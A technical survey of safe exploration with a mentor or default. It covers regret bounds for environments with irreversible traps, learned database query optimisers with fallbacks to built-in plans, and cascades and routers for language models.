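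If the agent goes to Hell and the reference policy goes to Heaven, the second formula gives a regret of 9,999 over 10,000 rounds. The first gives zero, because the reference policy could do no better from inside Hell. The first formula is suitable when actions do not affect which cases come next, as with a solver that handles unrelated formulas, but is misleading otherwise.

Learning in episodes can hide the loss in the same way. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that one common definition of regret compares the agent with the best policy in the current episode but takes everything from earlier episodes as given. Under this definition, an agent that entered a trap in episode 1 has no regret for it in episode 2. Other work avoids the problem by resetting the agent after each episode or by assuming that the environment has no traps.

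Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that asymptotic optimality can be a dangerous standard. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still possible from its current position, so an agent in a trap meets the standard easily. Cohen and colleagues prove that, unless the true environment offers a way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, such an agent eventually causes any given event or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

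The proof works because the agent can never rule out a hidden reward. Suppose it has jumped off a roof 50 times with bad results. In some computable environment that fits all its observations, the 51st jump leads to maximum reward forever. To be asymptotically optimal in that environment as well, the agent has to jump again. If each attempt carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

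Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It asks more often when it expects to learn more from the answer. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking falls to zero.

### Kosoy: a mentor that never enters a trap

Kosoy gives a regret bound that allows for traps and does not rely on resets. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent considers finitely many hypotheses about how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates to the mentor, then observes the result. Regret is relative to the best policy from the starting state, so it includes the full loss from falling into a trap.

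The mentor must never take an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, and in every state it must take an optimal action with probability above some ε. It can be far from optimal otherwise. In a problem without traps, even a mentor that acts at random meets both conditions.

The agent works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for that hypothesis.
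2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action according to every hypothesis that it has not yet discarded.
3. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

Let h be the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) as before. Kosoy's bound on total regret is of order h^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows like h^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million rounds gives a regret bound of about 32,000, or 3% of the maximum reward, and about 32 delegations.

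The other factors are much less favourable. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, they multiply the regret bound by at least 72, even if the theorem's unknown constant is only 1. The bound then falls below the maximum possible regret only for horizons longer than about 28 million rounds. The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5.

### Cohen and Hutter: assume the worst among likely worlds

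Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the requirement that the environment has finitely many states and allow what happens next to depend on the whole history. The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models and gives each a probability. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is on this list. Their only assumption about the mentor is that its policy is on a similar list of mentor-models.

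A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models, and uses that reward as its pessimistic estimate. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its beliefs. It asks when the sampled mentor would beat the pessimistic estimate in the sampled world by more than a random margin, or when the estimate is zero.

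In the limit, the agent's policy is at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls to zero. But this comparison again starts from the agent's own history, so an agent in Hell would satisfy it. Protection against Hell comes from a separate theorem. For an event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster,

probability that the agent ever causes E first ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w)

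Here w is the initial probability of the true world-model, and c depends on E. A computer must be able to detect E within certain limits on time and memory, but nobody needs to describe E in advance.

The proof uses a copy of the true world-model in which all rewards become zero forever once E happens. Until E happens, the copy and the original predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the copy. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either chooses something else or, if every option is worth zero, asks the mentor.

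The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, β must be 99.99999% to keep the risk below 1%. Letting the mentor act alone at first can raise w, because the agent learns about the world from those rounds.

The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But Cohen and Hutter do not bound the regret after a finite number of rounds, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of world-models.

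### Plaut, Zhu and Russell: payoffs as chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set reward aside and ask only whether an agent can avoid catastrophe. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided that none has happened before. The probability of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs, so regret is

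(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

with both products over the same inputs. The agent never observes these probabilities. It learns only which action the mentor takes when asked.

Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round makes this a stricter test than average regret. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe. The average added risk is 0.01% per round, but the agent survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret to approach zero as the run gets longer, while the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor also approaches zero.

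The agent cannot ask about every input, so it needs some way to apply earlier answers to new inputs. The paper's assumption, called local generalization, is that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x and μ is the payoff, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

for some constant L. With L = 1, using the mentor's answer for an input 0.01 away adds at most one percentage point to the risk. The 2025 paper gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer if they are otherwise alike.

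### Keep asking or almost surely fail

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in the worst case the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

The construction draws inputs uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 and divides the interval into f equal sections. In each section, one of the two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. The risk is highest at the centre of the section, where it is L/(2f), and falls to zero at the boundaries, so either action can be the safe one in the next section without breaking the similarity assumption. A query in one section therefore gives no information about which action is safe in any other.

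Suppose L = 1, the run lasts a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 times. With 10,000 sections, the agent never asks in at least 9,000 of them. It has to guess there, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Wrong guesses carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to be between the number of queries and the number of rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, the risks would be so small that the agent would have at least a 61% chance of surviving, even if it guessed wrong every time.

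The construction needs a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated. For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. An adversary may choose the distribution of each input but cannot concentrate it too heavily on a few inputs. If the adversary can choose the exact inputs, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that limits how many mistakes an adversary can force.

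The algorithm uses Hedge to predict what the mentor would do, and it asks the mentor in a random sample of rounds to keep learning. Before taking the predicted action, it looks for a similar earlier input for which the mentor took the same action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks the mentor. Hedge keeps mistakes rare. The distance check limits the harm from each mistake, because the mentor has taken the same action for a similar input, so the added risk is at most L times the distance. For n-dimensional inputs, total regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, which approaches zero as T grows.

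### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an environment with irreversible actions. Plaut and colleagues answered this in 2025 for Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and no resets. They measured regret on separate states. Earlier bounds of this kind, including Kosoy's, assumed a finite number of states, so an agent that ran long enough could ask about every one, but in the real world an agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

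The similarity assumption now applies to transitions. If the agent uses the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the next states change by at most L times the distance between the two states. The proof has three steps, called reductions. Each turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. As an example of how they fit together, suppose there are 10,000 rounds, two actions, L = 1 and a class of policies with Littlestone dimension 5, and that states are points on a line of length 1.

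**From constant feedback to occasional queries.** Suppose an algorithm that sees the mentor's action after every round makes at most 5 mistakes in predicting these actions. If the agent instead asks the mentor in a random tenth of the rounds and shows the algorithm only those, the algorithm still makes at most 5 mistakes in them. Because these rounds are a random sample, the expected total over all rounds is at most ten times that, or 50. In general, if R(k) bounds the regret over k rounds with feedback, the regret over T rounds with k expected queries is at most (T/k) × R(k).

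To limit the danger from its mistakes, the agent now also asks whenever the nearest earlier state with a suitable answer is more than 0.001 away. Each of the 50 expected mistakes then adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of at most 0.05. This rule requires more queries. Ignoring constant factors, the agent makes roughly 3,000 in total, with about 1,000 from the random sample, 50 because of mistakes and 2,000 to cover the line with answers for each action.

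**From little danger to high reward.** The third step leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the guarantee from the second step holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving to particular states. They split the agent's regret into two parts:

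- The agent may reach worse states than the mentor would. At any time, the probability of being in any given set of states differs by at most 0.05 between the two. With rewards between 0 and 1, this loses at most 0.05 per round, or 500 in total.
- The agent may choose worse actions in the states it reaches. If rewards satisfy the similarity assumption too, this adds at most 0.05 over the whole run.

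The agent's regret is therefore at most about 500 out of a possible 10,000. The general bound is (T + 1) times the total added danger over the whole run. If that total stayed constant, the bound would grow in proportion to T, so the total has to approach zero.

### What each extra dimension costs

In the example, covering a line with answers 0.001 apart takes about 1,000 queries per action. Covering a square takes about a million, so an agent with 10,000 rounds would ask in almost every round. In n dimensions, the number of queries grows like 1/rⁿ, where r is the permitted distance.

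For the final theorem, Plaut and colleagues set r = T^(−1/(n+1)) and use T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random queries. Total regret and total queries then both have the order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from logarithmic and other factors. The exponent is always below 1, so the average regret per round and the share of rounds with a query both approach zero. The table shows how slowly this happens, without the other factors.

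| Dimensions n | Exponent | Share after a million rounds | Rounds until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.917 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 0.955 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.995 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

With ten dimensions or more, the theorem's guarantee is not useful for a run of realistic length. This is not because mistakes are permanent, since Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for environments where every mistake is recoverable. Existing records of the mentor's behaviour could help, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with its own questions.

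### If the mentor is wrong or slow

Low regret relative to a mentor gives little assurance of safety if the mentor is unsafe. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that follows its mentor into Hell has zero regret. If a mentor has even a small risk of causing a catastrophe in every round, an agent that matches it will probably cause one in a long enough run. The 2024 paper replies that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

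Kosoy's agent can cope with a mentor that earns little reward, but not with one that sometimes enters a trap. It treats an action as safe if the mentor might take it, so it could regularly repeat a mistake that the mentor makes once in 10,000 rounds. Quantilizers, discussed later, limit how much more often an agent may take any action than a trusted policy does. Both papers by Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state, which a tired or distracted person may not do.

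A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous, even if they would never carry it out themselves. A mentor who chooses the action only needs to act safely, without having to judge unfamiliar plans.

All four approaches assume that the mentor responds before the agent has to act. A car moving at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in the five seconds a passenger might take to respond. Stopping to wait may solve this, but only if stopping is safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest their method for settings where people already work alongside the system, such as a surgeon supervising a surgical robot. They acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and suggest that future agents might learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as people do after food poisoning.

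### Recognising an unfamiliar state

The agent also has to know when to ask. The two papers by Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure the distance to earlier states perfectly. In the 10,000-round example, the agent asks about 2,000 times because a state is too far from earlier ones. If it mistook one in 1,000 of these states for familiar ones, it would act without asking about twice, and either action could be fatal. The limit of 0.05 on the added danger would no longer hold. The 2025 paper compares the requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar data, which nobody has built.

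The distance must also reflect what matters for safety. If the risk of cancer rises sharply for spots larger than 3 mm, an agent that compares only sizes will wrongly treat a 3.1 mm spot like a 3 mm one. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description or the value of L, as long as it can tell how close the nearest earlier state is. They consider this easier than building the description, though still far from trivial. The 2024 paper shows that without some assumption of this kind, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor's policy comes from a class with a finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated.

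## From 2021: learned database query optimisers that fall back to the built-in one

Unlike a mentor, who may be slow or unavailable, a database's built-in query optimiser is a default that is always available. It usually takes less than a second to choose how to carry out a query.

A query specifies which data the user wants but not how to find them. To find all films from 2020 with an actor born in Norway, for example, the database has to combine, or join, tables of films, roles and people. It can join them in several orders and by several methods, and a complete set of these choices is called a plan. *Lero* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a traditional optimiser as having three parts. One estimates how many rows each step will produce, another converts these estimates into a cost, and the third searches for the plan with the lowest cost.

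The estimates rely on simplifications, such as treating values in different tables as unrelated, and can be badly wrong. For example, the optimiser might expect one step to produce 10 rows and plan to compare each with every row of a million-row table, which would take 10 million comparisons. If the step produced 100,000 rows instead, the plan would need 100 billion comparisons.

Query optimisation is a good test for learned selectors. Engineers have tuned the default for decades, and every valid plan returns the same answer, so the loss is the running time. The losses also have a long tail. Zhao and Marcus (2026), in *Piece of CAKE*, note that trying a poor plan can waste minutes to hours.

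### Bao and Lero

Bao, which Ryan Marcus and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the built-in optimiser to construct query plans. It gives that optimiser different sets of hints, each of which forces or forbids certain operations, such as a particular kind of join. A learned model predicts how long each resulting plan will take, and Bao runs the plan with the shortest predicted time. Bao measures the running time of only that plan, so choosing hints is a bandit problem. To keep exploring, Bao uses Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random, favouring those that fit the data so far.

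Lero generates candidate plans by multiplying some of the optimiser's row estimates by factors from 0.01 to 100, so that the optimiser chooses different plans. It learns to compare two plans rather than predict their running times. A neural network gives each plan a score, with lower scores for better plans. Lero converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one plan is faster, using the same kind of formula as the model of user preferences in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*. Zhu and colleagues argue that comparisons are easier to learn than exact times, and choosing between plans requires only their order. However, the training labels record only which plan was faster, not by how much, so the training is not cost-sensitive.

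Lero starts by imitating the built-in cost model, so its first choices are almost the same as the default's. While the chosen plan runs for the user, idle machines run the other candidates. This requires extra computing but gives Lero nearly full feedback.

### Gains and regressions

Zhu and colleagues compared both systems with the optimiser in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, on queries the learned models had not seen. They used their own implementation of Bao. The table shows total running times in hours.

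| Test queries | PostgreSQL | Bao | Lero | Fastest plans found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STATS (146 queries) | 20.19 | 15.32 | 11.32 | 10.73 |
| IMDB (113) | 1.15 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| TPC-H (30) | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| TPC-DS (115) | 1.68 | 1.55 | 1.47 | 1.39 |

Lero's regret to the default was negative on all four benchmarks, and Bao's was positive only on TPC-H, at about 14 minutes. On STATS, however, Bao slowed down 29 individual queries and sped up 26. Its worst slowdown was 1,276 seconds (46.5%), on a query that went from about 46 minutes to 67. Lero sped up 33 queries and slowed down nine by more than a second, the worst by 246 seconds.

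These results also depend on having enough training data. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who include several of Lero's designers, found in *Eraser* that Lero did much worse than PostgreSQL on IMDB unless it trained on the whole training set.

Regressions are more common still when the test queries have a new structure. In *RELOAD*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) put all variants of a query on the same side of the split between training and test data. They counted a query as a regression if it never beat the built-in plan during training, or if it beat it at first and then got worse. To allow for noise, they ignored differences within two standard deviations of ten runs of the built-in plan. By this strict standard, Bao had regressions on 22 of 26 test queries, and another learned optimiser, Balsa, on 16.

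RELOAD tries to reduce this number by changing how Balsa trains. It replays pieces of earlier plans, favouring recent ones and those with large prediction errors, and it starts from parameters that suit several groups of queries. Regressions fell from 16 to nine. The number of queries that improved and then got worse fell from 12 to four, but the number that never beat the built-in plan rose from four to five. Total time on these queries was 36% lower than PostgreSQL's, although more than a third of them regressed. The improvement was measured but not proved, and new plans don't have to pass a test before they run.

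### Trial runs before release

A company can also look for regressions before customers encounter them. *PerfGuard* (Ammerlaan, Antonius and colleagues, 2021) describes how Microsoft tests new versions of the optimiser for SCOPE, its system for very large data jobs. Engineers rerun tens of thousands of jobs outside production with both the old and new versions, and investigate hundreds of regressions by hand.

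PerfGuard reduces this work by predicting where a learned feature will help:

1. It produces each job's plan with and without the feature, which is cheap because nothing runs yet.
2. A neural network compares the two plans and predicts (c − c′) / (c + c′), where c is the cost of the default plan and c′ the cost of the new one.
3. PerfGuard drops jobs with a predicted slowdown.
4. It spends a limited budget of trial runs on jobs with a predicted gain, to catch false positives.

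Ammerlaan and colleagues report an absolute error of 0.12 and about 20% incorrect selections. On this scale, if the predicted difference is zero and the error is 0.12 in the wrong direction, the job takes 27% longer than before. The prediction is therefore too imprecise to replace the trial runs, and its accuracy is measured rather than guaranteed. A trial run gives direct evidence about one job, but that evidence can become outdated when the data change.

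If the same query runs every day, the system can test several plans offline and keep the fastest. *DataSwift* (Lone, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, lists LimeQO and AutoSteer among the systems that do this, and notes that they rely on repeated queries to save time. The safety argument is that a plan that beat the default offline will keep beating it if running times don't change between the test and later use.

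Offline testing takes a limited amount of time because a trial can stop once it has run as long as the default. For a 10-second query, testing 48 alternatives takes at most 480 seconds. If the best one needs 8 seconds, it saves 2 seconds per run and makes up the testing time within 240 runs. Testing a query that runs only once takes more time than it saves.

### Uncertainty thresholds

For a new query, the system has to judge from the model's predictions whether to trust them. One method, used by the learned optimiser HyperQO, is to train several models and reject a plan when their predictions disagree. But models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, and Weng and colleagues found that HyperQO often rejected good plans and still let regressions through.

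DataSwift predicts a running time and an uncertainty for each hint, and rejects hints whose predicted gain is implausibly large or too small to matter. A bandit algorithm then chooses among the best remaining hint, any hint that worked on similar past queries, and the default plan.

Lone claims that including the default prevents slowdowns, because the bandit will settle on the default if the hints do worse. But a query can still take hours the first time the bandit tries a bad hint. DataSwift scores each hint by dividing the default's running time by the hint's, which a live system with partial feedback cannot calculate.

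In preliminary tests, one of 137 queries had a major regression, which Lone defines as running at least 20% and at least 5 seconds slower than with PostgreSQL. A query that slows from 1 second to 5.9 seconds therefore does not count. No query had a catastrophic regression, defined as running at least three times slower and at least 30 seconds longer. Lone gives no bound on regret, and even if future queries are random draws from the same population, zero catastrophic regressions in 137 queries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 2.2%. The median query ran about 5% slower than with PostgreSQL, while the slowest 5% of queries ran 1.4 times as fast.

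### Eraser's two-stage filter

Eraser works on top of an existing learned optimiser and removes plans for which the model's predictions seem unreliable.

Eraser's first stage looks for plans with features that did not occur in training, such as a new combination of tables or a new range of values. Testing every combination of new features would take too long, so Eraser generates plans with one new feature each and measures how well the model predicts their running times. If the predictions are poor, it rejects every plan with that feature. This assumes that a model that fails on one unfamiliar feature will do no better on several.

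The second stage uses decision trees to sort the remaining plans into groups, then checks the ratio of predicted to actual time in each group. If all the predictions in a group are about half the true time, Eraser doubles them. If some are half the true time and others are double it, Eraser rejects the group. For a model like Lero that only compares plans, Eraser instead checks how often the comparisons are right.

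To set the strictness of the filter, Weng and colleagues add up the time lost on queries that get slower, R, and the time saved on the others, B. Writing R′ and B′ for the totals after filtering, they minimise

(R′ − R) + λ (B − B′)

With λ = 1, this is the same as minimising R′ − B′, the total regret to the default. Weng and colleagues use λ = 0.8, so a lost second counts as much as 1.25 saved seconds. With λ = 0, savings would not count, and always using the built-in plan would be an optimal solution. They acknowledge that eliminating every possible regression would leave only the traditional optimiser.

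On IMDB with a quarter of the training data, Eraser's first stage alone removed 68% of Lero's regression and the second alone removed 57%. Together they removed 96%, and the average time per query fell from 7.8 to 4.2 seconds. Eraser also cut HyperQO's average from 5.9 to 4.1 seconds, even though HyperQO already has its own ensemble. The filter took at most 24 milliseconds per query on average.

By contrast, when Lero was trained on all the data, it beat PostgreSQL overall, and Eraser kept every plan that took more than twice as long as the default's. Eraser accepts or rejects plans in groups, so rejecting these slow plans would also have rejected plans that saved a lot of time. Keeping them is sensible for someone who wants to minimise total running time, but it leaves the worst regressions in place. The evidence for Eraser is experimental, and there is no proof that limits either the total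 loss or the loss on one query.

### Accepting only plans that have done better

Oracle's SQL plan management keeps a list of accepted plans for a query and adds a new plan only after test runs show that it performs better by a set margin. The new plans come from Oracle's conventional optimiser, which can change its choice after a software update or a change in the data. The same test could apply to plans from a learned optimiser.

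Older versions ran these tests in the background, where they had limited time and computing power. Chakkappen, Ziauddin and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time SQL Plan Management in Oracle*, describe a version that tests a new plan during a user's own query:

1. The database looks for an earlier plan that it can still reproduce and that has recorded results.
2. It runs the new plan once and measures processor time and the number of data blocks read.
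3. If the new plan did clearly better than the old plan's average, the database accepts it, provided that the old results still seem relevant.
4. If the new plan did worse, the database accepts the old plan and avoids the new one.

If the optimiser proposes a rejected plan again, the database runs the accepted plan under current conditions and compares the two again, because the old results may come from different conditions.

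Suppose a query normally takes 10 seconds and a new plan takes an hour. If the query runs 1,000 times, using the new plan every time adds almost 1,000 hours, while testing it once adds just under an hour. The test has no time limit, because Chakkappen and colleagues wanted to avoid failures that users would notice. The design therefore limits how many times a bad plan runs, but not how long a run takes. For queries that only read data, stopping the new plan after a set time and starting the old one would bound the delay. Sharing time between the two plans would also bound it, and the research system ROME already runs several plans in parallel and stops when the first finishes.

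Over five days, Oracle recorded 921,820 first tests of new plans on 20,015 databases. About 33% of the new plans did better than the old ones, 46% were similar and 21% did worse. Among those that did worse, the median plan read 3.84 times as many blocks as the old one, but the mean was 1,800 times and the maximum 6.7 million times. Chakkappen and colleagues count 189,208 prevented regressions, which is the 190,588 rejections minus the 1,380 they reversed after retesting. But they retested only 36,017 of the rejections. If the same 3.8% of the others were mistaken, that would be about 5,900 more.

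On a customer's set of 2,117 queries, processor time rose from 462 to 490 minutes while the tests were running, then fell to about 443. The method compares measurements for each plan, but it runs the new plan only once, which cannot show how much its performance varies, so the comparison is not a statistical test.

### CAKE

Testing every alternative takes much less time for smaller decisions. *Piece of CAKE* describes a system, CAKE, that chooses between kernels, which are low-level implementations of the same operation, such as two ways of sorting a small batch of rows. If one kernel takes 12 microseconds and another takes 6, running both takes only 18 and measures the speed of each.

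For each new batch, CAKE estimates the kernels' running times from similar earlier batches. If it has enough of these batches and a statistical test shows that one kernel is faster than each of the others, it uses that kernel. Otherwise it runs all the kernels and records their times.

Once the choices have settled, CAKE replaces this procedure with a regret tree, a decision tree trained to minimise lost time instead of the number of wrong choices. This cost-sensitive training is possible because CAKE has recorded every kernel's time on some of the batches.

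Zhao and Marcus prove that the probability of picking the wrong kernel for a given batch approaches zero as the history grows. They assume that similar batches have similar running times, that one kernel is clearly the fastest, and that measurement noise has limited variance. Their bound on this probability is

4σ² / ((Δ − bias)² N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Δ is the fastest kernel's advantage, N is the effective number of similar past batches, and the bias comes from using batches that are not identical. If Δ is twice σ and the bias is negligible, 100 similar batches reduce the limit to 1%.

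The theorem covers a version that repeatedly resamples past results, which adds 140 milliseconds to each query. It doesn't cover the faster approximation that Zhao and Marcus use in practice, or the regret tree. The theorem is also about choosing the fastest kernel, and doesn't bound total regret relative to the default.

Developers can give CAKE a fallback kernel and a time limit. If any kernel exceeds the limit during learning, CAKE stops learning and uses the fallback from then on. In tests against a rule that Zhao and Marcus had tuned for their hardware, CAKE reduced the slowest IMDb query from 187 to 54 milliseconds. On another data set, DSB, its total time was 4.95% longer than the rule's.

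## From 2023: routers and cascades for language models

When a query optimiser picks a poor plan, the user still gets the right answer, but later. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and some are wrong. The default is usually the strongest model available to the operator. It costs more than the alternatives and still makes mistakes, so a system can match the default and be wrong.

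*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes two ways to use a cheaper model. A router reads the prompt and chooses a model before any model has answered. A cascade runs the cheaper model first and passes the prompt to a stronger one only if the answer seems unreliable.

A cascade's extra monetary cost is easy to bound. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per prompt and the default costs 20. If the cascade escalates every prompt to the default, each prompt costs 21 cents instead of 20, so the extra cost is never more than 5%. The cascade saves money if it escalates fewer than 95% of prompts. The number of wrong answers has no such automatic limit, because the default never runs when the cheap model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

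### FrugalGPT and RouteLLM

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built cascades of three models from a pool of 12 commercial ones. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, scored the reliability of each answer from 0 to 1. One task was to classify the movement of the gold price from financial headlines. The cascade accepted an answer from GPT-J, a cheap model, if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-L, also cheap, with a threshold of 0.37, and then GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate.

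A cascade can beat its default because models make different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and GPT-J was right. On three data sets, the cascades matched the best single model's accuracy at 59% to 98% lower cost. These measurements don't guarantee similar results on later prompts. Chen and colleagues note that the training examples should come from the same distribution as those prompts, or a similar one.

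In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Each router estimates the probability that GPT-4 would give a better answer than a cheaper model, Mixtral 8x7B, and sends the prompt to GPT-4 if this probability is above a threshold. The table shows how many prompts had to go to GPT-4 to reach a score halfway between the two models' scores. For each benchmark, it gives the result for the best of four routers trained with extra data.

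| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Halfway score | Sent to GPT-4 by the router | Sent to GPT-4 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (conversation) | 9.3 | 8.8 | 13% | 49% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 81 | 75 | 35% | 50% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86 | 75 | 34% | 50% |

The reported cost savings, by factors of 3.66, 1.41 and 1.49, are the ratios of the last two columns, so they compare the router with a random choice rather than with always using GPT-4. The paper describes the halfway score on GSM8K as 87% of GPT-4's quality, but wrong answers per 100 questions rise from 14 to 25, which is a regret of 11 to the default.

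Routers trained only on the votes did about as well as random choice on MMLU and GSM8K. Ong and colleagues attribute this to the questions being unlike those in the training data. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions, less than 2% of the training data, reduced the share sent to GPT-4 from 45–56% to 35–41%, depending on the router.

### A bound on the answers a cheap model keeps

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, prove a bound for cascades of language models that act as judges. Each model predicts which of two responses people would prefer and has a confidence between 0 and 1. The system keeps the prediction if the confidence is at least λ. The aim is to choose λ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

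error rate among the predictions kept ≤ α

The method finds λ as follows:

1. Collect a calibration set of cases with known human preferences.
2. Start with a high threshold, and count the predictions it keeps and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few errors would still have probability δ.
4. If the limit is at most α, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

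Suppose there are 500 calibration cases, and α and δ are both 10%:

| Threshold | Predictions kept | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 39 | 9.8% | 11.9% |

The threshold of 0.80 fails, so the system uses 0.90, keeping 40% of the predictions and escalating the rest. Choosing by observed error rates alone would give a threshold of 0.70 and keep 80%, but with much weaker evidence that the true error rate is below 10%.

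This procedure is called fixed-sequence testing. A threshold is bad if its true error rate is above α, and each bad threshold passes its test with probability at most δ. Because the tests follow a fixed order and stop at the first failure, the system can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one passes. The probability of a bad choice is therefore at most δ, however many thresholds are on the list. The first threshold must keep enough cases to be able to pass, though. With α and δ at 10%, a threshold that keeps fewer than 22 cases fails even with no errors.

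In a cascade of m models, each model's tests use δ/m instead of δ and include only the calibration cases that earlier models did not keep. The models' probabilities of getting a bad threshold then add up to at most δ. With three models, the limit would be 3.3%, and the 0.90 threshold in the example would only just pass, because the probability of 12 or fewer errors would be 3.2% if its true error rate were 10%.

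Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of summaries, with 500 calibration cases and a target of 90% agreement with people. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the cascade met the target 90.8% of the time, as expected with δ = 10%. A single model with its threshold chosen by its observed error rate met the target only 48% to 79% of the time, depending on the model.

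The last model in this cascade can also abstain, and the cascade judged only 56% of the summary pairs. A service that has to answer every prompt would need to send the rest to a default, and the bound would not cover those answers.

The bound holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the system then keeps fewer predictions. To improve the scores, Jung and colleagues prompt each model up to five times, with examples of different people's choices, and average the results. On chatbot answers, this version cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. A version with one prompt per model cost 0.66 times as much and judged almost as many cases (61% compared with 63%).

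### From an error rate to regret

Suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts, the cheap model keeps 400 of them with an error rate of at most α = 10%, and the default answers the rest. The cheap model then makes at most 40 errors in expectation. The expected regret is at most 40 errors if the default would have answered all 400 correctly, and at most 10 if it would have made 30 errors on them. The expected regret per prompt is therefore at most α times the share of prompts that the cheap model keeps. Like the average-case bounds for selectors, this bound applies to a rate and does not limit the harm from any one answer.

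The result depends on the calibration cases resembling the later ones. Jung and colleagues tested a change in distribution by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The cascade still met its target of 85% agreement in 91% of trials, but the share of cases judged fell to 55%. This was a mild change, since all the cases came from Chatbot Arena. RouteLLM's results on exam questions show that a larger change can make a learned router useless. Replacing or updating a model also requires a new calibration, because its errors and confidence may change.

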